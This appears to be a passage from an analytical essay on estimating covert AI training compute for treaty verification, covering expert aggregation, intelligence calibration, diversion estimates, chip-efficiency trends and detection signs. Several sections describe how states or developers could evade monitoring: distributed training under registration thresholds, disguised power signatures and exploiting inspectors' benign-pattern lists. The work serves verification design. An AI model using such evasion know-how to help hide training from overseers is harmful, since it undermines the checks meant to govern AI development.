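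When new evidence arrives after the experts have answered, the result of ordinary averaging depends on whether the analyst combines the estimates before or after updating them. For a tip-off with a likelihood ratio of 20, combining first gives 81% and updating first gives 64%, while the geometric mean gives 70% either way. The 81% is correct if one expert is right and nobody knows which, because the tip-off should also increase the analyst's trust in the expert who said 40%. Updating each estimate separately and then weighting all three equally leaves out that increase.

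### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Equal weights are hard to justify if some experts are much better than others. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that weights experts by their performance on test questions. The organisers know the answers to these questions, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

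The method then gives each expert a calibration score, which measures how well the true values fit the expert's stated ranges, and an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.

With ten test questions, about nine true values should fall inside a well-calibrated expert's ranges, half of them above the expert's medians and half below. An expert who has four true values inside the ranges on each side of the median, one below the ranges and one above, gets a calibration score of about 0.83. An expert who has only three inside, four below and three above gets about 0.0001. Narrower ranges could not make up for the second expert's poor calibration, because information scores differ much less between experts than these calibration scores do.

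Test questions for experts on hidden computing would be easy to write. Experts could use images to estimate the power of data centres whose operators have disclosed the true figure, or estimate the number of chips in smuggling cases that courts have settled. The answers would show which experts are far too confident. But skill at estimating the size of a known site may not carry over to judging what share of hidden sites a search would miss, and no test questions exist for that judgement.

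### The compound in Abbottabad

In 2011 US officials had to judge whether Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. CIA analysts had found the compound by following a courier. They could see that its residents took unusual care to stay out of sight, but they had no picture that identified bin Laden.

Mark Bowden's *The Finish* (2012) recounts estimates of the probability that Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. The analyst leading the search said 95%, and several others were around 80%. Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, said 60%. A separate team that reviewed the case for weaknesses went as low as 40%. They all had largely the same evidence, and Morell attributed the difference to experience. The counterterrorism analysts had recently had a run of successes, while he remembered the CIA's mistakes over Iraq's weapons. He told President Obama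 that the circumstantial case for those weapons had been stronger than the case for bin Laden's presence.

Obama found the range of numbers unhelpful and told his advisers that it was a coin flip. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015), argue that a range like this can always be reduced to a single figure. Weighting estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% equally gives 69% as an ordinary average and 75% using the geometric mean of odds. Both are well above 50%, and disagreement among advisers is not itself a reason to move to that figure.

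Obama ordered the raid anyway, so reading the estimates as 50% did not change the decision. Any probability high enough to justify the risk of a raid would have led to the same choice. The uncertainty probably mattered more to the choice of method. Bombing the compound would have endangered fewer Americans, but it could have left doubt about who had been inside, which a raid would settle.

Friedman and Zeckhauser think a statement of confidence is most useful if it tells the decision maker how far the estimate might move when new information arrives. If analysts give a government a 60% estimate about a suspected data centre and say an inspection would move it close to 0% or 100%, the government has a good reason to ask for the inspection before deciding. If they say that nothing it could collect this year would change the estimate much, it has little reason to delay its decision.

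Bin Laden was there, so the analyst who said 95% came closest. But one case can't show that this analyst judged probabilities best, because events with a 40% probability also happen quite often.

### What happened when researchers scored intelligence forecasts

Judging an expert takes many forecasts with known outcomes. *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, examined 1,514 forecasts from the reports of a Canadian government unit that covered the Middle East and Africa and that Barnes had once directed. The analysts had given their forecasts numerical probabilities, which is unusual in intelligence work, and the study compared those probabilities with what happened.

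Mandel and Barnes measured two kinds of accuracy in analysts' forecasts. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Calibration means that, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The analysts did very well on both. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, and everyone did better on easier questions.

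Their main fault was underconfidence. Likely events happened more often than the analysts said, and unlikely ones less often. The underconfidence was greater for hard questions and for those that mattered most to policy. Few forecasts fell between 40% and 60%, so the analysts had not been hedging by staying near 50%. Mandel and Barnes could remove much of the underconfidence afterwards by moving the probabilities closer to 0% or 100%.

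A 2018 follow-up by the same researchers, covering about 2,000 forecasts, again found good accuracy. In the United States, Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner (2018) found that a prediction market run inside the intelligence community was more accurate than the forecasts in intelligence reports. But the reports mostly expressed probabilities in words, so readers had to infer the numbers, and Mandel objected in 2019 that the comparison partly measured these readers' guesses.

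Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports the opposite pattern to the Canadian record. Nearly 2,000 national security officials from NATO countries and their partners judged the chances that various statements were true, and most were heavily overconfident. The difference may be that the Canadians wrote about regions they followed every day and their managers reviewed their work, while Friedman's officials answered a survey on a wide range of subjects. An expert on chips who has to guess a foreign government's intentions is probably closer to Friedman's officials. It would therefore be a mistake to push experts' estimates of hidden training towards 0% or 100% just because that correction worked for the Canadian analysts.

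### How much computing could a government divert?

The most developed estimate for hidden AI computing comes from *Covert AI Projects*, a supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which set out *Plan A* in July 2026. The supplement considers a Chinese effort to divert chips that starts a year before the agreement takes effect. It estimates that the effort could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% (80% interval) of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

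The interval depends on the world's total computing capacity, which in the scenario is about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. That makes the interval 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. Soon after publication, the model's median was about 1.5 million. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000. Even 200,000 H100e would be enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 15 days.

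The interval also assumes that both governments are competent, China at diverting chips and the United States at carrying out *Plan A*. The second assumption is generous. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and self-interest. If the United States started late or inspected half-heartedly, the amount diverted could be well above 1.4%. That would not show the interval was wrong, because it only covers the case where the plan is carried out competently.

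Astral Codex Ten summarises the estimate as 1.5% of chips left untraced, which is near the top of the interval. It then treats this as grounds for confidence that at least 98.5% of China's chips would be in monitored data centres. That doesn't follow, because the estimate is a share of the world's computing. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that China has around 9% of the world total, so 1.4% of the world's computing would equal about 15% of China's.

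Some chips may also have disappeared long before the year of preparation begins. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips already make up almost half of China's AI computing.

### Diverted is not the same as undetected

The 0.1% to 1.4% range is an estimate of what a government could divert, before accounting for later detection. American analysts could also have strong suspicions by then and still be "without unambiguous evidence".

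A covert project has to stay hidden for years after it gets its chips. The authors think other countries would very likely detect a project with 500,000 H100e, but in the branch that includes one, they assume that the United States can catch it only while it is diverting chips, not after it starts running. In the main scenario, new lie detectors and verification methods make everyone confident by 2040 that no such project exists.

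A project's chance of staying hidden depends heavily on the assumed yearly chance of discovery. At 5% a year, a project would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years, compared with 11% at 20% a year. The amount of hidden computing is the same in both cases until someone finds it. It would therefore be wrong to estimate that amount by multiplying 500,000 H100e by 11% to get 55,000, because the project is either still entirely hidden or has been found.

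Astral Codex Ten reports the team's calculation that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage, so the relevant period is roughly ten years. That calculation depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. In a post the day after AI 2040 appeared, its co-author Thomas Larsen gave the team's best guess that with a tenth of the computing, the last stretch of progress to superintelligence would take six times as long (80% interval 3.5 to 8). If the same factor applied again to a project with a hundredth of the computing, a year's progress would take about 36 years (range 12 to 64). Algorithms leaking from open projects would shorten this. The time available for detection is therefore at least as uncertain as the number of chips.

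Members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects, so collecting their estimates privately, as the workshop did, could show whether the published interval is wide because everyone is unsure or because several confident people disagree.

Critics of the plan disagree about whether it overstates the danger. In an online discussion, one argued that the United States and China would both be too afraid of AI to try a covert project, and put the chance that spies would expose one at over 70%, at least in a world that had also dismantled its chip factories. Another replied that fear would only make governments agree on a stricter limit, and that each would still gain by secretly exceeding it. The 0.1% to 1.4% range doesn't resolve this disagreement, and an analyst can't use it as a base rate, because it describes how much a determined government could divert, not how likely any government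 is to try.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how to make computing visible but lacks procedures for making decisions. This gap is serious for covert projects because two governments could accept the same estimate of hidden computing and still disagree about whether a 30% probability of a covert project justifies an inspection or ending the agreement.

### Forecasts that never get an answer

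Checking calibration requires comparing probabilities with outcomes, which are rarely known for hidden training. The workshop's forecast could have a known outcome by the end of 2035 if the AI system in question exists by then, because it should eventually become clear whether a government led the project. A forecast that a country has no hidden project is harder to confirm, because even if nobody exposes a project, one may still be hidden. Exposing a project would show that the forecast was wrong.

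When some projects are never exposed, accurate estimates can look too high. Suppose an analyst gives each of 100 countries a 10% chance of having a hidden project, and exactly ten of them have one. If investigators expose only five, the recorded rate is 5%. The analyst's estimate then appears twice as high as it should have been, while an estimate of 5% would appear perfectly calibrated. Correcting future estimates down to 5%, as one might after a study like Mandel and Barnes's, would make them too low because the record omits the projects that investigators missed.

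Governments can partly get around this by asking experts questions whose answers will become known. They might ask whether an inspection of a particular building will find more than 1,000 undeclared AI chips, or whether a company will be able to show inspectors the chips listed in its import records. Over a few years, the results would show which experts to trust on cases that end in an inspection. They would not cover buildings that never looked suspicious enough to inspect, including well-hidden sites.

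## When the link between a sign and hidden training breaks

An analyst can measure a sign's detection rate and false alarm rate only at particular sites in a particular year, and then has to apply them elsewhere. A sign is stable if both rates stay the same across times, places and actors. No sign of hidden training is perfectly stable, but some are much more stable than others, usually because of what causes them.

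### Signs that training causes and signs that only accompany it

A small causal diagram shows the difference:

```
plan for a large model → training → electricity use → heat
plan for a large model → large campus ← slow links between sites
```

Training has to produce heat, because the energy it uses ends up as heat. Large campuses, however, have accompanied training because links between distant sites were too slow, so developers planning large models put their chips in one place. If the links improve enough, the campus can disappear while the training continues, and analysts could not predict that change from past campuses.

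The likelihood ratio for a heat signal is its detection rate divided by its false alarm rate. The causal link between training and heat helps keep the detection rate stable, but not the false alarm rate, which depends on everything else that produces heat. A boom in ordinary data centres can therefore raise the false alarm rate.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, study when a finding from one setting holds in another, which they call "transportability". They analyse it with selection diagrams, which are causal diagrams with extra marks wherever the two settings may differ. Under the formal definition in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), a causal relation is transportable if the old findings, together with observations from the new setting, give the same answer in every model that fits the diagram.

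If two populations differ only in their mix of ages, an analyst can take the old result for each age group and reweight it to match the new population. The same method could work for heat images. Suppose they reveal 90% of sites in dry regions and 40% in cloudy ones. A test country with 80% of its sites in dry regions would have a detection rate of 80%. In a country with only 20% in dry regions, the rate would be 50%, which the analyst could work out from weather records without a new test.

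Reweighting fails if owners in the new country also shield their cooling equipment, because the 90% and the 40% are then both wrong. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) includes examples of models that rule out any transfer. The theory addresses the effects of deliberate interventions, so it applies to detection rates only if nothing else causes both the training and the sign. It also assumes the diagram is correct, so an analyst who forgets to mark a difference between the countries will get a confident wrong answer.

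### The same run on fewer megawatts

A 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s draws about 38 MW. If computing per watt grew by a factor of 1.6 each year, the same run would draw less than 4 MW after five years.

Most measured rates are a little lower. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports a 1.4-fold improvement a year, a figure its *AI energy use* still uses. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) finds that the energy per operation of data centre chips falls by 31% a year for 16-bit arithmetic, and by 42% a year in the least precise format each chip supports. Under Koomey's law, a long-run observation described in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), efficiency doubles every 1.57 years. The chipmaker AMD projects a 20-fold cut in electricity for the same work between 2024 and 2030, according to DataCenterNews,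 but this is a target, not a measurement.

The early years also account for much of the 16-bit trend. Energy per operation fell 11-fold between Nvidia's P100 in 2016 and its A100 in 2020, but only 2.9-fold, or 1.31-fold a year, between the A100 and the B200 in 2024.

| Trend | Gain per year | 38 MW run after five years | Years until it draws 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to B200 | 1.31 | 10 MW | 5.0 |
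| Leading AI chips | 1.40 | 7.1 MW | 4.0 |
| Data centre chips, 16-bit | 1.45 | 5.9 MW | 3.6 |
| Koomey's law | 1.56 | 4.2 MW | 3.0 |
| AMD's projection | 1.65 | 3.1 MW | 2.7 |
| Data centre chips, lowest precision | 1.72 | 2.5 MW | 2.5 |

The last column matters because 10 MW is roughly where Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite searches to start failing. On these trends, a sign that works for a 10^26 FLOP run on H100s would stop working for the same run on chips two and a half to five years newer. But the efficiency of whole sites seems to improve more slowly than that of single chips. Four years after the H100 appeared, the run would still need about 25 MW at the 1,180 H100e per megawatt that Epoch AI lists for Colossus 2.

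Physics limits how far efficiency gains can cut a training run's power draw, but estimates of the limit differ widely. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* puts the minimum for today's kind of chip at around 100 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) per operation. An H100 at its best uses about 700, so the 38 MW run could not fall much below 5 MW. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that efficiency could still rise about 200-fold, which would take the run down to 0.2 MW, the load of an ordinary commercial building. The estimates differ partly because Ho and colleagues count very simple 4-bit operations. They also aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

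Better algorithms reduce the FLOP needed for a given ability, though not the power needed for 10^26 FLOP. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about threefold a year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Five years at that rate, combined with chips improving 1.4 times a year, would reduce 38 MW to about 30 kW. But a LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests a far higher rate, though one commenter calls its method unreliable because the results span such a wide interval. A government that lowers its threshold to keep up with better algorithms would therefore need to find ever smaller buildings by satellite, and nobody can predict well how quickly they would shrink.

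Greater efficiency makes heat and power weaker signs of a training run of fixed size, the kind most rules define, but a secret project that tries to match the leading developers would become easier to detect. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), computing for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the power they need has doubled annually. Five more doublings would turn 38 MW into 1.2 GW.

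Smaller sites are also quicker to build. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, but xAI brought a 140 MW one online in 122 days (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). A detection rate for construction work measured on two-year projects would overstate the chance of detecting a four-month project.

### When training looks like ordinary use

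Developers once trained language models mainly in one long run over a body of text, with all the chips working in step. They now also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers to a problem and developers adjust it towards those that scored well. Writing these answers is the same kind of computation as serving customers, so a detector built to recognise the older kind of training may miss much of the newer kind.

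Some ordinary work triggers false alarms in power monitoring designed to detect training, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* warns that large batches of offline work, or servers that only process users' prompts, may also do so. The paper's false alarm rate applies only if a real site's ordinary work resembles the simulated work used in the test.

Even a site used only for training may not be breaking a rule. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs account for less than a quarter of research and development computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest goes to experiments and unreleased models. In 100 days, a 38 MW site could complete either one run of 10^26 FLOP or ten runs of 10^25 FLOP, with the same heat output and electricity bill.

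Growth in lawful computing raises the false alarm rate. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Capacity to run AI agents grew even faster, 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In an invented example, a country has 1,000 innocent large sites, and 50 of them, including 20 ordinary AI data centres, show a heat signature. If the number of those data centres doubles every year, there will be 160 after three years, and 190 of 1,140 innocent sites will show the signature. If the detection rate stays at 90%, the likelihood ratio falls from 18 to about 5. An analyst still using 18 would overstate the strength of the evidence more than threefold, even if their assumptions about training were correct.

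On-site generators are becoming a less useful sign of hidden training because AI companies now install gas turbines to avoid waiting for grid connections, as Ostrovsky explains.

### Training spread over many sites

The strictest published proposal for registering clusters, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, covers those above 16 H100e. A cluster just under that limit draws about 20 kW, roughly as much as 17 American homes, and would not stand out in a heat image or a utility record. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulates whether a well-funded developer could train a large model on many such clusters linked by ordinary internet connections.

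Training can be dispersed across many clusters, but the hardware cost grows much faster than the size of the run because coordination wastes more computing as the number of clusters increases. Rahman estimates the hardware at $1.6 million for 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. At 10^25, dispersed training costs about three times as much as training in one place.

The resulting model would also be weaker than expected for its size. Rahman estimates that, after adjusting for quality, the $3.8 billion run is equivalent to only 2.1×10^25 FLOP of well-organised training in a single data centre. That is about a fifth of the 10^26 FLOP limit the developer would be breaking.

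These prices assume a run of about two years. Rahman writes that a six-month run would still pass the thresholds by wide margins, but this doesn't fit the paper's cheapest cases, which only just pass them in two years. The same hardware would do about a quarter of the work in six months, so a developer with that deadline would need at least four times as much hardware.

The evidence behind the simulation is also weaker for the higher thresholds. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8×10^23 FLOP, about half the lowest threshold (10^24) and 200 times less than the highest (10^26). Rahman describes most of the extrapolations as pessimistic about the evader, but lists some optimistic assumptions, such as a large enough supply of fresh training text. The finding therefore seems solid at 10^24 FLOP but is closer to an informed guess at 10^26.

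Rahman also rates the countermeasures. These ratings are judgements, not measured detection rates.

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
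| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

Rahman recommends the last four. A chip registry becomes more useful because dispersed training wastes computing and so needs more chips. But the location checks require features that current chips lack and that owners mostly can't add later, so for years the checks would not cover chips already in use. Counting a cluster's memory as well as its speed would raise the cost of an illicit 10^25 run by about half and require about five times as many sites.

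More sites mean more people who might talk and more chances of discovery. Suppose each site independently has a 2% chance of exposure. With 34 sites, the chance that at least one is exposed is about 50%. With 4,700 sites, it would be 99% even if each had only a 0.1% chance. However, Rahman concedes that a regulator that finds one small cluster might fail to prove that it belongs to a network.

Dispersal thus makes signs tied to a building less stable, and signs tied to chips and people somewhat more useful. But counting AI chips depends on how they are defined, and Scher and Thiergart warn that the definition may not last, since gaming chips could become useful for large training runs. They expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice anyone pooling consumer hardware on a large scale.

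Lawful developers may soon spread their training across several sites as well. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt campuses first. The largest American power plant generates about 7 GW, so one plant could hardly power a 10 GW run. Once distributed runs are common, heavy traffic between data centres will be poor evidence of wrongdoing.

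### When the people under suspicion know the signs

Some signs would weaken as computing became more efficient and more dispersed, even if nobody were trying to hide it. A government or company that knows what investigators look for can also change its behaviour to avoid detection, as Syria did when it disguised the shape of its reactor.

Concealment weakens the evidence from a clean search more than the evidence from an alarm. Suppose 90% of hidden sites show a heat signature when their owners know nothing about thermal satellites, but only 30% do when the owners know and take precautions. With a 5% false alarm rate, the likelihood ratio of a heat signature falls from 18 to 6, which is still fairly strong evidence. A clean image, which used to divide the odds of a hidden site by 9.5, now divides them by only about 1.4, so it provides almost no evidence that a site is absent. A government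 could therefore keep making good use of its alarms while being far too reassured when there are none.

The harder a sign is to suppress, the longer it is likely to last. In a small experiment, the most effective disguise against a power meter required 93% more computing. Staying out of the news is much easier, yet news stories and permits led Epoch AI to most of the data centres in its database. The public evidence that works best on developers with nothing to hide would therefore probably be the first to disappear if developers tried to conceal their training.

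Investigators can keep some of their methods secret, but a rival government has little reason to accept an accusation based on evidence it can't examine. An inspector's tools can also become liabilities. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* suggests keeping a list of each facility's harmless power rhythms to avoid false alarms, but notes that an operator who learned the list could exploit it.

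### From one number to a range

In the earlier worked example, a heat signature, a trade anomaly and a tip-off together gave an 88% chance that a site was hidden. Their likelihood ratios were 18, 20 and 20, and the starting probability was 1 in 1,000. If growth in ordinary computing or concealment by owners makes a ratio uncertain, the analyst can vary it from 2 to 20 and report the resulting range of probabilities.

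| Ratios that could be anywhere from 2 to 20 | Chance that the site is hidden |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| Heat signature | 44–89% |
| Heat signature and trade anomaly | 7–89% |
| All three | 0.8–89% |

The range is useful when every value in it leads to the same decision. A government that inspects any site with at least a 30% chance of being hidden should inspect this one even if the heat signature is unreliable. If the trade anomaly is also unreliable, the range extends both above and below 30%, and the government should find out more about one of the two signs before deciding.

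The three signs could easily give false alarms together, so the 0.8% should not be treated as the chance of three independent errors. A boom in lawful AI data centres would produce more hot buildings, more chip imports and more hotline reports from neighbours.

Choosing a range for the likelihood ratio takes judgement, but past changes in a rate are one guide. In Kimpson's single-chip study, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, the monitor had a false alarm rate of 0.6% during inference on its test day, but a monitor set up from one day's recording wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days. If detection were near-perfect in both cases, the likelihood ratio would be about 170 with the first rate and 3 with the second, a much wider spread than a range of 2 to 20.

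### What it costs to keep the rates current

The most direct remedy is to measure the rates again as technology changes. If investigators checked 100 innocent sites and five showed a heat signature, the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate would be about 1.6% to 11%. With a detection rate of 90%, the likelihood ratio would be between 8 and 55. Halving the width of the confidence interval would take roughly four times as many sites, and investigators would have to repeat the survey after a few years. The survey also would not measure how often hidden sites escape notice.

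*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* recommends setting a power meter's alarm threshold using recordings from the same facility when no training is running. Inspectors may have to witness those recordings being made.

To measure how often its analysts find hidden sites, a government could hide one of its own and see whether they detect it. With real chips, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would cost about $500 million, since Rahman assumes $25,000 per chip and roughly doubles that to cover servers and networking. Electric heaters could imitate the heat and steady load of a 10 MW site for around $600,000 a month, if power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, but they would not test detection through trade records or tip-offs. If analysts found all ten of ten such sites, the detection rate would be at least 74%, at 95% confidence, but only for sites hidden as well as the government's own team can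 hide them.

Owners can't escape random inspections by suppressing a sign. Random inspections also show how often sites that raise no alarm are hiding training, which a search guided by alarms can't reveal. However, most random visits find nothing. Rahman cites the inspections that the United States and Russia made of each other's nuclear facilities from 2011, at 18 a year. If a country had 1,000 large sites and one was hiding training, 18 random visits a year would have a 1.8% chance of finding it each year and about a 17% chance over ten years. A sensible programme would probably reserve a minority of its visits for random sites and use the rest for sites that the evidence makes suspicious. Neither kind of visit reaches a building that is missing from the list of known sites.

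Another approach is to rely on signs that training can't avoid, such as power use and heat. This makes the detection rate more stable but causes more false alarms, because every computer uses power and gives off heat. Kimpson and colleagues also found that a power reading is a poor guide to how much computing took place.

Chip production is a better sign for now because so few companies are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. They expect tracking of new chips to keep working as training thresholds fall. The industry could become less concentrated, though they think this is unlikely in the next few years. Analysts should not assume the concentration will last longer than that.

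### Whether an unstable number is worse than none

A critic could reasonably argue that unstable numbers do more harm than good. An official who reads "88%" may never learn that it comes from a five-year-old survey, and the figure will look more scientific than a colleague's hunch. People also copy numbers from one report to the next long after the conditions behind them have changed.

An analyst who calls a heat signature "highly suspicious" without giving a number still assumes that few innocent sites look the same, and that assumption can go out of date as easily as a stated number can. The agencies that called Iraq's aluminium tubes "compelling evidence" had in effect given them a high likelihood ratio. If they had written that ratio down, someone might have asked how often Iraq bought such tubes for rockets. When a ratio is recorded with its date and source, critics can challenge it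 specifically, and the next analyst can replace one input without starting over.

The midpoint of a range from 0.8% to 89% is about 45%, but reporting that figure would be misleading because nothing in the evidence favours it. Sometimes an analyst can't tell whether a sign's likelihood ratio is above or below 1. For example, a sudden drop in a company's published research could mean that it has started a secret project or that it has run out of money. Such a sign can still help investigators decide where to look next, but they should leave it out of the calculation.
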